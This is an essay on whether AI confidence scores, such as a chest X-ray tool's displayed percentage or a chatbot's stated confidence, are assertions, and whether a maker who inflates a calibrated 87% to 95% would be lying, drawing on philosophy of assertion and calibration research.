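# Whether a numeric AI confidence score is an assertion

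## Assertion, and the percentages shown beside AI outputs

An AI confidence score is a percentage that an AI system gives with an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Programs that read medical images print such scores beside their findings, and chatbots write them when a user asks how sure they are. It is unclear whether such a score is an assertion, meaning that whoever shows it claims that something is the case. A doctor who tells a colleague "I am 87% sure it's pneumonia" has made a claim, and she has lied if she thinks the chances are even. A confidence score may instead be like the reading on a thermometer that runs two degrees high, which is wrong but not a lie.

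Suppose a chest X-ray tool prints "Pneumonia: 87%" beside an image, and 87% of the cases it marks this way turn out to have pneumonia. Its maker notices that doctors rely on the tool too little, and considers printing 95% on those cases instead. This might help, since Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that overstating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions, although *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that such scores do harm. The 95% would be an altered number, meaning one that differs from the system's best calibrated estimate, but would it also be a lie?

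The tool is invented, but hospitals use products much like it. *Chest X-ray AI* (2025), a brochure from the South Korean company Lunit, describes a "confidence bar" with a score from 0 to 100 that reflects the probability that a lesion is present. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) studies a different product in a Turkish emergency department that scores each of eight findings from 1 to 100. Numbers like these are displayed scores, which the interface prints beside an output, outside any sentence. A chatbot might instead look at the same case and write, "I am 87% confident that this is pneumonia." That is a stated confidence, a percentage inside the model's own text, and it at least has the form of something a doctor would say.

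### Force and content

Philosophers separate the content of an utterance, or what is said, from its force, or what the speaker does with that content. A doctor who says "The patient has pneumonia" asserts that content. If she says "Does the patient have pneumonia?", she asks about the same content without claiming it. If she says "If the patient has pneumonia, she needs antibiotics", she only supposes that the patient has pneumonia, though she asserts the whole conditional, which can be true whether or not the patient is ill. Only the first utterance gives "the patient has pneumonia" what the logician Gottlob Frege called assertoric force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, C. S. Peirce added that one can also "merely express" a proposition, and that it remains the same proposition in all these uses.

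People can also assert, ask about or suppose that the probability of pneumonia is 87%, so agreeing on what the number means would not settle whether anyone claims it. An out-of-date label on a bottle still describes the contents in some sense, but nobody now puts that description forward as true. A displayed score might be like that old label, or like one that a pharmacist has just attached.

Grammar alone doesn't settle whether the chatbot's full sentence or the X-ray tool's fragment is an assertion. Speakers normally assert with a full sentence in the indicative, and "Pneumonia: 87%" has no verb. But the philosopher Robert Stainton has pointed out that people often assert things with fragments, for instance by pointing at a man and saying "John's father". Actors, on the other hand, speak complete indicative sentences on stage without asserting anything.

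### Lying and misleading

Force matters because, on the standard philosophical view, to lie is to assert something one believes to be false. Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, illustrates the role of asserting with a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday but knows he was killed soon afterwards. If the doctor answers "He's fine", she lies. If she answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", most people would say that she misleads the woman without lying, because she only implies that he is alive.

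Philosophers call this kind of implied content a conversational implicature. The hearer works it out from what the speaker said, assuming that the speaker is being helpful. One way to tell an implicature from an assertion is to imagine accusing the doctor of lying. After the second answer, she can reply, evasively but consistently, that she claimed only to have seen the son, not that he was fine. After the first answer, she has no such reply. The maker of the X-ray tool might similarly reply that it displayed a score and never claimed that the chance was 95%. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether the display was an assertion.

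An older and stricter definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls the traditional one, requires that a speaker make a statement to another person, believe it to be false, and intend that person to believe it. The statement must use conventional signs, such as words, Morse code or gestures with a settled meaning. A man who wears a wig to look younger deceives people but doesn't lie, because he states nothing. A person can also lie to others through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine.

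Philosophers dispute parts of both definitions. Some think a lie has to be false as well as disbelieved, but Viebahn reads the experimental evidence as favouring the view that a true statement can be a lie. On that view, the maker could be lying in showing the 95% even if 95% of the next batch happened to have pneumonia. Others deny that liars must intend to deceive, since a witness under threat may lie by saying "I didn't see any murder" to an investigator he knows won't believe him. This second dispute doesn't affect the example, because the maker presumably wants doctors to believe the 95%.

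Many definitions of lying require language, and a number at the end of a coloured bar is barely language. Viebahn argues that people can also lie with pictures, for example by doctoring a photograph to show two acquaintances kissing and sending it to a friend without comment. In an experiment he ran with Alex Wiegmann, participants rated cases like this as lies about as firmly as they did spoken lies. If that's right, the sparse format of a displayed score doesn't by itself rule out its being a lie.

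### What theories of assertion look for

Theories differ on what it takes to assert something. In one family of theories, assertion is the act governed by a particular rule, called the norm of assertion. In Timothy Williamson's version, the rule is that one must assert only what one knows. Rival versions replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. Someone who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, just as a player who commits a foul is still playing football.

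A second family of theories defines assertion by the speaker's attitude. To assert something is to express the belief that it is so, or to present oneself as believing it. Liars do this too, without having the belief. In a third family, to assert something is to commit oneself to it. Peirce held that an asserter becomes liable to penalties if the content is false, and Robert Brandom that she becomes responsible for defending it if someone objects. Neri Marsili's definition of lying requires both commitment and an act of saying. The families aren't strict rivals (Peirce drew on both commitment and the expression of belief), but each would have one look for something different in the case of the X-ray tool: a rule that the number could break, a belief that it could express, or somebody who has to answer for it.

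### Credence and calibration

The doctor's "87% sure" reports a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes credences as mental states that, together with what a person wants, help explain what the person does. A doctor with a credence of 0.87 that a patient has pneumonia will probably start antibiotics, and one with a credence of 0.1 probably won't.

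Calibration is a different matter. It is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so it belongs to a whole run of cases and doesn't require anyone to believe anything. With $y$ for the event and $\hat{p}$ for the predicted probability, *The role of trustworthy and reliable AI for multiple sclerosis* gives the condition as

$$P(y \mid \hat{p}(y)=\alpha)=\alpha$$

Of 1,000 patients whose X-rays the tool marks 87%, about 870 have pneumonia and 130 don't. If the maker printed 95% on the same X-rays, a doctor who trusted the number would expect 50 patients without pneumonia, but there would still be about 130.

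Calibration is also separate from discrimination, the ability to score sick patients above healthy ones. If a maker raised every score but kept their order, a test of discrimination would give the same result. Park and Hwang (2024), in *Caveats in Using Abnormality/Probability Scores from Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, note that researchers and regulators have paid calibration little attention, and that nobody knows how well most commercial tools are calibrated. Damar and Yaman couldn't check the calibration of the Turkish hospital's tool because they had no access to scores of 50 or below.

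Nor does calibration travel well. Park and Hwang give the formula from Bayes' theorem: if a fraction $p$ of patients have the disease before the test, and a result is $L$ times as common among the sick as among the healthy, then the probability of disease given that result is

$$\frac{pL}{1-p+pL}$$

If a certain score is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, the score corresponds to a probability of 87% in an emergency department where 40% of the patients X-rayed have pneumonia. In a clinic where 10% have it, the same score corresponds to 53%. The running example therefore has to assume that the tool is calibrated for the hospital that uses it, which most makers could not show.

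### How the numbers are made

An image classifier computes a number between 0 and 1 for each finding, and the software rescales it for display. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* describes the steps for an earlier version of Lunit's product. A neural network turns the X-ray into a coarse map of how probable a lesion is at each location. The software takes the highest value on the map as the score for the whole image and reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. This procedure does not guarantee that 87% of the images with a score of 87 will show disease, and neural networks often produce values bunched near 0% and 100%.

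Developers can correct for this afterwards, by recalibration. They collect cases in which they know the outcome and fit a formula that maps the raw scores to the observed frequencies. In the logistic version, which *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG for Diastolic Dysfunction in Congenital Heart Disease* uses for a heart test, the formula is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

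where $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the data fix $a$ and $b$. If the raw scores are too high by a factor of two in the odds, for example, the correction turns a raw 93% into 87%.

Hwang, Kim and Lee tested eight recalibration methods on a commercial chest X-ray model in *Automated identification of chest radiographs with referable abnormality with deep learning* (2020), using images from 1,135 emergency patients. Before recalibration, the model overestimated the likelihood of abnormalities, with an average calibration error of about 7 percentage points and a maximum of about 18. All eight methods reduced the average error, to between 1.5 and 3.6 points, and six did so without making the model worse at distinguishing abnormal X-rays from normal ones.

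A displayed number can legitimately differ from the network's raw output. Recalibration, for example, changes the number to bring it closer to the observed frequency. The maker who wants 95% could use the same formula with a different constant, one that nearly triples the odds, but this would move the number away from the observed frequency. An altered number must therefore be compared with the best calibrated estimate, not the raw output.

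Keeling and Street distinguish three ways to get a confidence score from a language model. A researcher can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 runs out of 100, she infers a confidence of about 95%. She can also give the model the claim, ask "True or False?", and read off the probability it assigns to "True" as the next word. Or she can ask the model how confident it is and take the percentage it writes.

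This last number, the stated confidence, differs from the others. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that it is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. Results from this year give that some support. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate wasn't the best calibrated. Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that they give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right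 or wrong.

Stated confidence shouldn't be dismissed too quickly, though. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the percentages chat-trained models wrote were better calibrated than their internal probabilities. But a well-calibrated number produced by any of these methods might still have no credence behind it. Keeling and Street point out that an engineer who only wants a useful signal can train a model to produce calibrated percentages without caring whether they reflect anything the model believes.

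### Claim or reading

One view is that someone, perhaps the company, uses the X-ray tool's display of "Pneumonia: 87%" to assert that pneumonia has this probability, much as the doctor does when she gives her own figure. On this view, displaying 95% would be a lie if whoever makes the assertion believed the probability was 87%.

The other answer is that the number is an instrument reading. It carries information because the tool's output reliably varies with what is in the patient's lungs, and nobody uses it to claim anything. Printing 95% would then be tampering with a gauge rather than lying, though it might still be dangerous and deceive people.

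An example from the literature on lying shows the difference between conventional and natural signs. The word "WOMEN" on a restroom door is a conventional sign, which someone put there to tell people something. Women going in and out are a natural sign of the same fact, but they aren't telling anyone anything. A displayed score has features of both. The digits and the word "Pneumonia" are conventional signs that a company chose, but which digits appear depends on the X-ray.

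## What a displayed percentage says

Nobody can assert a bare number, because an assertion must be something that could be right or wrong, and "87%" alone is neither. "Pneumonia: 87%" is only slightly better, because readers can't tell from it how the number relates to the word. If the display is an assertion, readers must get the rest of its content from somewhere else.

### Fragments as assertions

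People constantly make assertions in conversation without using full sentences. Stainton (2000), in *The Meaning of 'Sentences'*, imagines a speaker pointing at a chair and saying "Reserved for tonight". The hearer assumes that the speaker wants to tell her something, applies the phrase to the obvious object, and concludes that the chair is reserved for tonight. In Stainton's view, the speaker has asserted that, although he uttered only an adjective phrase. The phrase isn't a sentence in its grammar or meaning, but people can use it alone to perform a speech act, which is all that assertion requires.

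Some opponents reply that the speaker did use a whole sentence but left part of it unpronounced, as in "Alex does too". Stainton answers that such sentences need an earlier sentence to fill the gap, so nobody can open a conversation with "Alex does too", whereas a customer can walk up to an apple cart and begin with "Two red apples". The X-ray tool's display is like the customer's order in this respect, since it appears without anyone having typed a question.

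Stainton counts an isolated phrase as a speech act only if it meets four requirements, which Thompson (2011) lists in *Speech Acts and Sub-Sentential Speech*. The act must have linguistic form, unlike a kick under the table. It must have a proposition as its content and a definite force, such as that of a claim or a question. The speaker must also put the content forward literally, not just hint at it. A printed noun and numeral plausibly have linguistic form, but their content and force are harder to establish.

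*Are There Any Subsentential Speech Acts?* (Odrowąż-Sypniewska, 2017) discusses an example from the philosopher Jason Stanley, in which a thirsty man staggers up to a street vendor and says "Water!" Stanley argues that this is no speech act because nothing settles its force, that is, whether the man is stating, requesting or ordering something. Stainton and Reinaldo Elugardo reply that the force of whole sentences can be just as unclear. If a manager tells a subordinate who is also her friend, "You must turn in your final report before you leave", she may be asking, ordering or describing office rules, but she has certainly performed a speech act. So uncertainty about the force of a displayed percentage doesn't show that it has none.

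Stainton holds that a speaker who uses a fragment asserts whatever proposition results from adding the minimum to the words. In a review of Stainton's book *Words and Thoughts*, Machery gives the example of someone who sees George W. Bush on television and says "Elected by Karl Rove". Under this rule, she asserts that Rove elected Bush, and merely conveys that Rove's tricks got him elected. Thompson objects that many additions are often equally small, so speakers who use fragments suggest a range of propositions without asserting any. Devitt (2018) takes a middle position in *Sub-Sententials*, holding that speakers occasionally assert only part of a proposition and the hearer has to supply the rest.

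Thompson's objection applies to the X-ray tool with some force, since "Pneumonia: 87%" on its own could even mean that the disease fills 87% of the lung. Stainton's usual answer is that full sentences are imprecise too: someone who steps off a roller coaster and says "I loved it" may not know whether "it" was the ride or the whole experience, queue included. That answer is less reassuring for a medical score, where the differences between possible meanings matter. But a maker can publish an explanation of the score, as Lunit does in its brochure, and the fragment can then have a more definite content than many spoken sentences.

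The display might still be more like a title or a label than a remark, though the number is harder to treat as a label because 87% can be too high or too low, unlike a label. Stainton sets book titles aside because it is unclear whether printing one is a speech act with a content and a force. Odrowąż-Sypniewska mentions the linguist Jason Merchant's proposal that some fragments work as labels. Someone who points at an empty chair and says "An editor of *Natural Language Semantics*" labels the chair with a description of the person it is for. "Pneumonia" could label an X-ray in the same loose way.

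Machery raises a more general worry that fragments may work as assertions only because speakers also have whole sentences. With a system of signs that has no sentences, people might be able to convey things but not assert them. The tool's output, taken by itself, would be such a system. But its words and numerals come from a language the maker and the doctors share, which does have whole sentences, so the worry doesn't rule out treating the display as an assertion.

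### Four candidate contents

Suppose the tool prints "Pneumonia: 87%" for one patient in the hospital where it is calibrated. The display could have at least four contents.

A displayed percentage might be a guarded diagnosis that the patient has pneumonia. The diagnosis is false if she doesn't have it, so about 130 of 1,000 such displays would be false. If the maker displayed 95% for the same X-rays, the diagnosis would be false for the same 130 patients, because the new number would make it less guarded without changing its content.

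The score might instead mean that the probability that this patient has pneumonia is 87%. That could be true even if she turned out to be healthy, since unlikely things happen, but it would be false if the probability were different. What would make the probability different depends on the kind of probability meant. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) gives the example of Amy, who thinks it 50% likely that her package has arrived. The package already has or hasn't arrived, so the physical chance that it has is now 1 or 0, and Amy can't have that chance in mind. Likewise, the patient already has pneumonia or doesn't, so the physical chance that she has it is also 1 or 0. If the probability is instead the degree to which some evidence supports the diagnosis, 87% is false when that evidence supports it to a different degree, so it matters a great deal which evidence is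 meant. A doctor who has examined the patient might be right to put the probability at 40% given everything the doctor knows, while 87% is right given the X-ray alone.

A third possibility is a claim about a group: 87% of the cases that the tool scores like this have pneumonia. If the hospital followed 1,000 such patients and found that only 600 had pneumonia, the claim would be false there, whatever the diagnosis of the patient on the screen. The claim must also specify a place or population, because the same score corresponds to 53% in the clinic described earlier, where pneumonia is rarer. The 87% claim would be false for the clinic's patients but could still be true for the emergency department's. A claim of 95% would be false for both.

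Finally, the display might report only that the model's output value is 0.87. A fault in the display software could make this false, but poor calibration couldn't. If the model computes 0.87 and the interface prints 95%, the report is false, but the maker could make it true by building the same increase into the last step of the model, so that the output value is 0.95. Doctors would see the same screen and treat the same patients either way, so a reading that makes one report false and the other true probably doesn't capture what matters to them.

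### Whether the number is a hedge

The number in the guarded diagnosis weakens the force with which someone puts forward "the patient has pneumonia", while in the probability claim it is part of what the person puts forward, which can still have full force. The same difference appears in ordinary speech. Benton and van Elswyk compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think" in *Hedged Assertion* (2020). Both speakers present the proposition that Jane left, but the second takes less responsibility for it. Other hedges, such as "reportedly" and "perhaps", indicate weak evidence.

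The same words can hedge in one conversation and not in another. If someone asks who left the party and hears "Jane probably left the party", a natural objection is "That's false. Only Jack left." This objection is about whether Jane left, and "probably" was a hedge. If the question was who *probably* left, the natural objection is that it's highly improbable that Jane did, and "probably" was part of the content. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know what is wrong with her patient could object to the display by saying, "No, it's heart failure." A colleague deciding whether the odds justify antibiotics could object, "No, it's 60% at most." The display doesn't show which question the percentage answers, so the percentage could be a hedge for the doctor but not for her colleague.

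Low scores fit the hedging account badly. A tool like the Turkish hospital's scores eight findings at once, and most of the scores will be low for most patients. "Pneumonia: 4%" can hardly be a cautious way of putting forward that the patient has pneumonia. If scores below some point instead put forward that she doesn't have it, the content would flip somewhere on the scale with no change in the format. If the number is part of the content, 4% and 87% work in the same way.

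Benton and van Elswyk offer another test. "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds contradictory, while "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine. They take this as evidence that an unhedged assertion requires knowledge and that a hedge signals that the speaker lacks it. "Pneumonia, 87%, but I don't know that she has it" also sounds fine, but it would whether the number is a hedge or the speaker is asserting a probability, since in neither case does she claim to know the diagnosis. A more useful sentence is "The probability of pneumonia is 87%, but I don't know that it is". It sounds wrong, which suggests that when someone spells the claim out in full, the number is part of what she asserts.

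The hedging account does explain why the size of the number matters to a listener. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows what she says, while a hedge cancels that signal and indicates a weaker position. He says hedges exist to alert hearers to risk. If they only protected speakers, hearers would gain nothing from them and would have reason to suspect deception. A hedge therefore changes both the attitude the hearer may reasonably form and what the speaker is responsible for. "Possibly" hedges more than "probably", and 87% would hedge more than 95%. A maker that displayed 95% when its evidence supported only 87% would indicate a stronger position than it had and invite doctors to be too confident.

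Philosophers dispute whether someone who hedges asserts anything. Benton and van Elswyk describe a traditional classification in which asserting, guessing, conjecturing and predicting are different acts, each tied to a different epistemic position. If assertion requires knowledge, a hedged statement is one of the other acts. Rachel McKinnon treats all these acts as assertions of different strengths, and requires only that the speaker have supportive reasons. Benton and van Elswyk object that this makes it hard to see what a speaker is hedging against. But they admit that the traditional classification may need as many speech acts as there are epistemic positions a speaker can occupy. For a display that runs from 0 to 100, this would have the strange result that "Pneumonia: 87%" and "Pneumonia: 88%" are two different kinds of act.

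### Moss's probabilistic contents

If the number belongs to the content, one can still ask what kind of content that is. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives an unusual answer in her 2018 book *Probabilistic Knowledge*. A probability function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each proposition, in a way that obeys the rules of probability. Moss takes the content of "the probability of pneumonia is 0.87" to be the set of all the functions $\mu$ that give pneumonia that number:

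$$\{\mu : \mu(\text{pneumonia}) = 0.87\}$$

The probability functions in this set all assign 0.87 to pneumonia and can differ about everything else. They are abstract objects that a theorist uses to describe thought and talk, and speakers needn't have heard of them. Easwaran (2018), in a review of *Probabilistic Knowledge*, stresses that they don't represent physical chances or degrees of evidential support. A doctor believes the content if the function that describes her credences is in the set, which means that her credence in pneumonia is 0.87.

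Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, explains how people could assert a probability. On a standard picture, an assertion that everyone accepts rules out some of the possibilities that a conversation had left open. In Moss's version, it rules out probability functions. Suppose two doctors have left open any probability of pneumonia between 0.5 and 0.99. If one says "It's 87% likely" and the other accepts this, they keep only the functions that give pneumonia a probability of 0.87. If she had said 95%, they would have kept only those that give it 0.95, and no function gives it both values. So a doctor who believes the probability is 87% but says 95% makes an unhedged assertion that is incompatible with her own belief, which looks much like an ordinary lie.

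Moss's account also covers complicated thoughts. A person can think that pneumonia is likely, that it is more likely than heart failure, or that it is as likely as heart failure if the patient has a fever. A theory that keeps probability out of the content of these thoughts needs a different attitude for each. Moss needs only belief, with a different set as the content of each thought. Easwaran finds this convincing as a description of language, whether or not it describes how people think.

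Moss also appeals to disagreement. A criminal in Paris says that it's unlikely that James Bond is in London. An eavesdropper in London replies, "No it's not", which seems fair even if the criminal has judged his own evidence correctly. Moss concludes that he can't have been talking only about his evidence. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical note on the book, objects that this kind of reply no longer works when the criminal gives a number. If he says that it's 0.1 likely that Bond is in London, then "No it's not, he's almost certainly in London" sounds wrong, because the criminal had allowed for the possibility that Bond was there. The eavesdropper can disagree with his figure, or call it inaccurate if she knows where Bond is, but she can't contradict it.

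According to the note, this is because credences are never true or false, only more or less accurate. An exact probability is a forecast, which is graded by how well it fits what happened. One method gives each forecast a penalty of $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The penalty for a forecast of 87% is 0.20 bits if the patient has pneumonia and 2.94 bits if she doesn't, while for 95% it is 0.07 or 4.32 bits. Averaged over the 1,000 patients, the penalty is about 0.56 bits for the calibrated number and 0.63 for the altered one. The maker who printed 95% wouldn't be asserting anything false, but it would be issuing a worse forecast than it could have, although 95% would score better on 870 of the 1,000 patients.

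The evidence from conversation seems too weak to support this conclusion. If someone says that pneumonia is 87% likely, "No it's not, it's 60% at most" is a natural reply, and it directly contradicts the figure. The eavesdropper's choice of reply may be what sounds odd in the Bond example.

The note has a stronger argument, which starts from something Moss accepts. If the patient has pneumonia, it isn't 87% likely that she has it, because it's certain. If she doesn't, it isn't 87% likely either. She either has it or doesn't, so it isn't 87% likely that she has it. The same reasoning would refute every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Moss replies that the meaning of words like "likely" depends on how the context divides up the possibilities. The context separates the cases with pneumonia from those without in the two conditional steps but not in the conclusion, so "likely" changes meaning.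 The note answers that one can take each case separately and reach the conclusion within it, which leaves no step where the meaning could change. Moss could respond that for her "she has pneumonia" and "she doesn't" are sets of probability functions, and that the two sets don't cover every function, since one that gives pneumonia 0.87 is in neither. But this would make "if she has pneumonia, it isn't 87% likely that she does" a truism, and Moss treats claims of that form as substantive.

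More sympathetic readers have doubts about the same part of the theory. Easwaran says the most troubling question left open is what determines how the possibilities are divided. Greco notes that Moss wants it to be true both that each ticket in a fair lottery is a probable loser and that the winning ticket isn't, so the context has to divide the possibilities differently for the two claims. A doctor could likewise say that each patient marked 87% probably has pneumonia, and that the 130 healthy ones among them probably don't. Both claims seem right, but it would be awkward if the content of the X-ray tool's display depended on which one she had in mind.

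### Probability as an ordinary subject

Lennertz argues that a credence is a thought about evidential probability, meaning the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. On the most common version of this view, Amy's credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived is a belief that her evidence makes this 50% probable. Moss also thinks that credences are beliefs, but Lennertz's view needs no new kind of content. The object of the belief is an ordinary proposition with probability as part of its subject matter, much as weight is part of the subject matter of "the parcel weighs two kilos". That proposition is true or false in the ordinary way if there are facts about how far evidence supports things, and Lennertz is moderately optimistic that there are.

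The best-known objection is that someone can have a credence without the matching belief about probability. Suppose Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the largest known prime is 1 or 3. Her evidence settles the matter, since she knows how to calculate the digit, but she hasn't done the calculation. She may reasonably be 50% confident that the package has arrived. Yet she doesn't believe that her evidence makes this 50% probable, because she knows that her evidence makes it either certain or impossible. Similarly, a doctor in the hospital might think that a good enough radiologist could settle the diagnosis from the X-ray, and still be 87% confident herself because she can't read it that well.

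Lennertz answers that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting something here means relying on it for some purpose. For example, an engineer might use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while believing that Einstein's are closer to the truth. Similarly, Amy can rely on the 50% figure when she bets on the package or asks a neighbour to fetch it, even though she knows it isn't the real probability. Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is itself a credence or only looks like one from the outside.

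Even if the objection succeeded, it would count only against a theory of what credences are. People could still say that the evidence supports pneumonia to degree 0.87, and they would be wrong if it didn't. But if the percentage is an ordinary claim about evidence, some apparent disagreements aren't real. An 87% based on the X-ray and an examining doctor's 40% based on everything she knows can both be true. On Moss's account the two contents are incompatible, which better fits the impression that the doctor has rejected the displayed figure.

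### What is left to assert

Someone could assert three of the four contents without any special theory of hedging or content: the frequency among similar cases, the model's output value, and the probability, if it concerns what some evidence supports. If the probability claim has a Moss-style content instead, people can assert it only if they can assert things that aren't ordinary propositions, and the critical note denies that they can. The content of the guarded diagnosis is an ordinary proposition, but offering it with reserve may be a weaker act than asserting it.

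Whether a maker that changes 87% to 95% is asserting a falsehood depends on what the percentage means. If the display gives a frequency, the altered number is false, and the maker's own test data would show it. The same is true if it gives a probability, provided that the calibrated estimate is the right measure of what the X-ray supports. If it gives a guarded diagnosis, however, the maker puts forward that the patient has pneumonia, which it has good reason to think true, and exaggerates only how well placed it is to say so. It would then be wrong to accuse the maker of asserting something it believed to be false, even though doctors would be just as overconfident as a result.

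## Truth and knowledge norms applied to a probability

Under the truth norm, one must assert only what is true. Under Williamson's stricter knowledge norm, one must assert only what one knows. Nobody can know something false, so a speaker who obeys the knowledge norm also obeys the truth norm. To see what either norm would require of the X-ray tool's maker, suppose for now that the maker does use the display to assert something.

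### Arguments for the knowledge norm

Williamson's best-known argument uses a fair lottery. Suppose it has 2,000 tickets and the draw has taken place, but nobody has heard the result. A friend tells a ticket-holder, "Your ticket didn't win." She is 99.95% likely to be right, yet many people think she shouldn't say this flatly. Williamson's explanation is that she doesn't know it, and that no probability short of 1 would make up for that. If he is right, a maker that flatly asserted "This patient has pneumonia" based on a score would break the knowledge norm whether the score was 87%, 95% or 99%, even if the patient did have pneumonia.

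The knowledge norm also explains why "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds contradictory, like the earlier sentence about Jane leaving the party. To assert it properly, a speaker would have to know both that it's raining and that she doesn't know it's raining, which is impossible. Finally, people often respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", even though the speaker never mentioned knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out that she can't acceptably reply that she never claimed to know.

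The last argument is probably the weakest. "Are you sure?" is just as natural a response, so the same reasoning would show that people may assert only what they are certain of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a speaker can usually meet the challenge by giving good reasons, without proving that she has knowledge.

The knowledge norm also seems too strict in some cases. Suppose a clock stopped days ago at 4.35, and someone happens to look at it at exactly 4.35. They don't know the time, but there seems to be nothing wrong with answering "4.35" if a stranger asks. The truth norm has a similar problem when a man says "I have a cat at home" without knowing that thieves have just taken it. Defenders of both norms reply that these speakers break the rule but have a good excuse. An AI tool's maker would have the same excuse if a hospital replaced its scanner overnight and the tool's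 scores came out too high the next morning, but not if the tool printed 95% when the maker's own test data gave 87%.

### Asserting what one merely believes

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that people may assert what they believe, and that belief requires much less confidence than philosophers tend to think. Their main evidence is ordinary conversation. In one example, John is bringing a takeaway, and Liam thinks it 55% likely to be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam can say, "He'll bring Indian." In another, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. Someone who is asked who will win can reply, "It'll be Claire", though her chance is only 25%.

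On this view, a belief is a person's best guess about a question. A good guess has to be informative as well as likely to be true. Liam could be certain that John will bring something for dinner, but saying so wouldn't help anyone.

Mandelkern and Dorst also answer the argument from "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining". A game-show contestant who doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began can admit this and then, when the host insists on an answer, say, "The war started in 1760." But he can't say, "I have no idea when the war started, but the war started in 1760." He lacks knowledge in both cases, so a rule requiring knowledge doesn't explain why only the second remark sounds absurd. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds wrong too, and surely nobody has to be willing to bet their life on everything they assert. They suggest instead that anyone who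 asserts something must *act* as if absolutely certain of it, though only within that one speech act. They admit they don't know why there would be such a rule.

Under their norm, a doctor who thinks pneumonia is 87% likely may tell a colleague, "It's pneumonia." They allow that some settings, such as testimony under oath, call for a higher standard, and a hospital may often be one of them. If the colleague was about to withdraw treatment for heart failure, she could reasonably complain that the doctor hadn't mentioned the 13% chance that it was something else.

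The X-ray tool's display differs from the doctor's flat statement because it includes the doubt. If asserting a diagnosis means acting as if certain of it, nobody can use "Pneumonia: 87%" to assert flatly that the patient has pneumonia. The percentage must be either a hedge or part of what is asserted. So the weaker norm makes a diagnosis easier to assert only when it is given without a number.

If the maker asserts the probability itself, displaying 95% violates even this lenient norm, because the maker believes the figure is 87%. But if the display is a guarded diagnosis of pneumonia, changing the number to 95% does not violate the norm, because the maker believes the patient has pneumonia whichever number is displayed.

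### One patient and a thousand

The truth norm gives a similar result for the guarded diagnosis, because it applies to the diagnosis and not to the number beside it.

If the number is part of the content, it can be false, but one patient's outcome can't show that it is. A healthy patient marked 95% is some evidence against the number, since healthy patients are 2.6 times as common at a true rate of 87% as at 95%. However, 5 in every 100 patients would be healthy even at a true rate of 95%. Twenty patients are also too few to settle much. About 17 of them would have pneumonia at a true rate of 87%, but there would be 17 cases or fewer about 8% of the time even at a true rate of 95%.

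A thousand patients are enough. At a true rate of 95%, with one patient's illness independent of another's, the expected number of pneumonia cases is 950, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 7$$

The hospital finds about 870, which is more than 11 standard deviations below the expected number. If the 95% was a claim about the frequency in this group of patients, the count shows it was false. If it was a claim about each patient's probability, the count doesn't strictly contradict it but makes it practically impossible to believe.

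The frequency will hardly ever be exactly 87%, but a score of 87% can still meet the truth norm because people don't use numbers that strictly. Easwaran, describing Moss's account of loose speech, gives the example of someone who says that a meeting starts at "precisely 3:00". The stated time only has to be close enough for the purpose. If the frequency is 86.8%, a score of 87% is close enough for deciding on antibiotics, but a score of 95% is not.

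The truth norm gives less guidance on the other contents. If the display reports only the model's output value, the norm would forbid showing a higher number than the model produced, but permit changing the model to produce a higher number. And if exact probabilities are forecasts that can't be true or false, as the critical note on Moss's book holds, no percentage could satisfy the truth norm. The norm would then have to govern some other act, and forecasts would need their own rule, perhaps one requiring the most accurate number available.

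### Whether a credence can be knowledge

The knowledge norm raises a further difficulty, since a doctor who is 87% sure is by her own account not certain. Pavese's *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* describes as standard the assumption that partially believing something doesn't amount to knowing it. Moss (2018) rejects this assumption, arguing that a credence of 0.4 that it's raining can be knowledge, just as a full belief can. By the same reasoning, a doctor's credence of 0.87 could be knowledge, even though she doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia.

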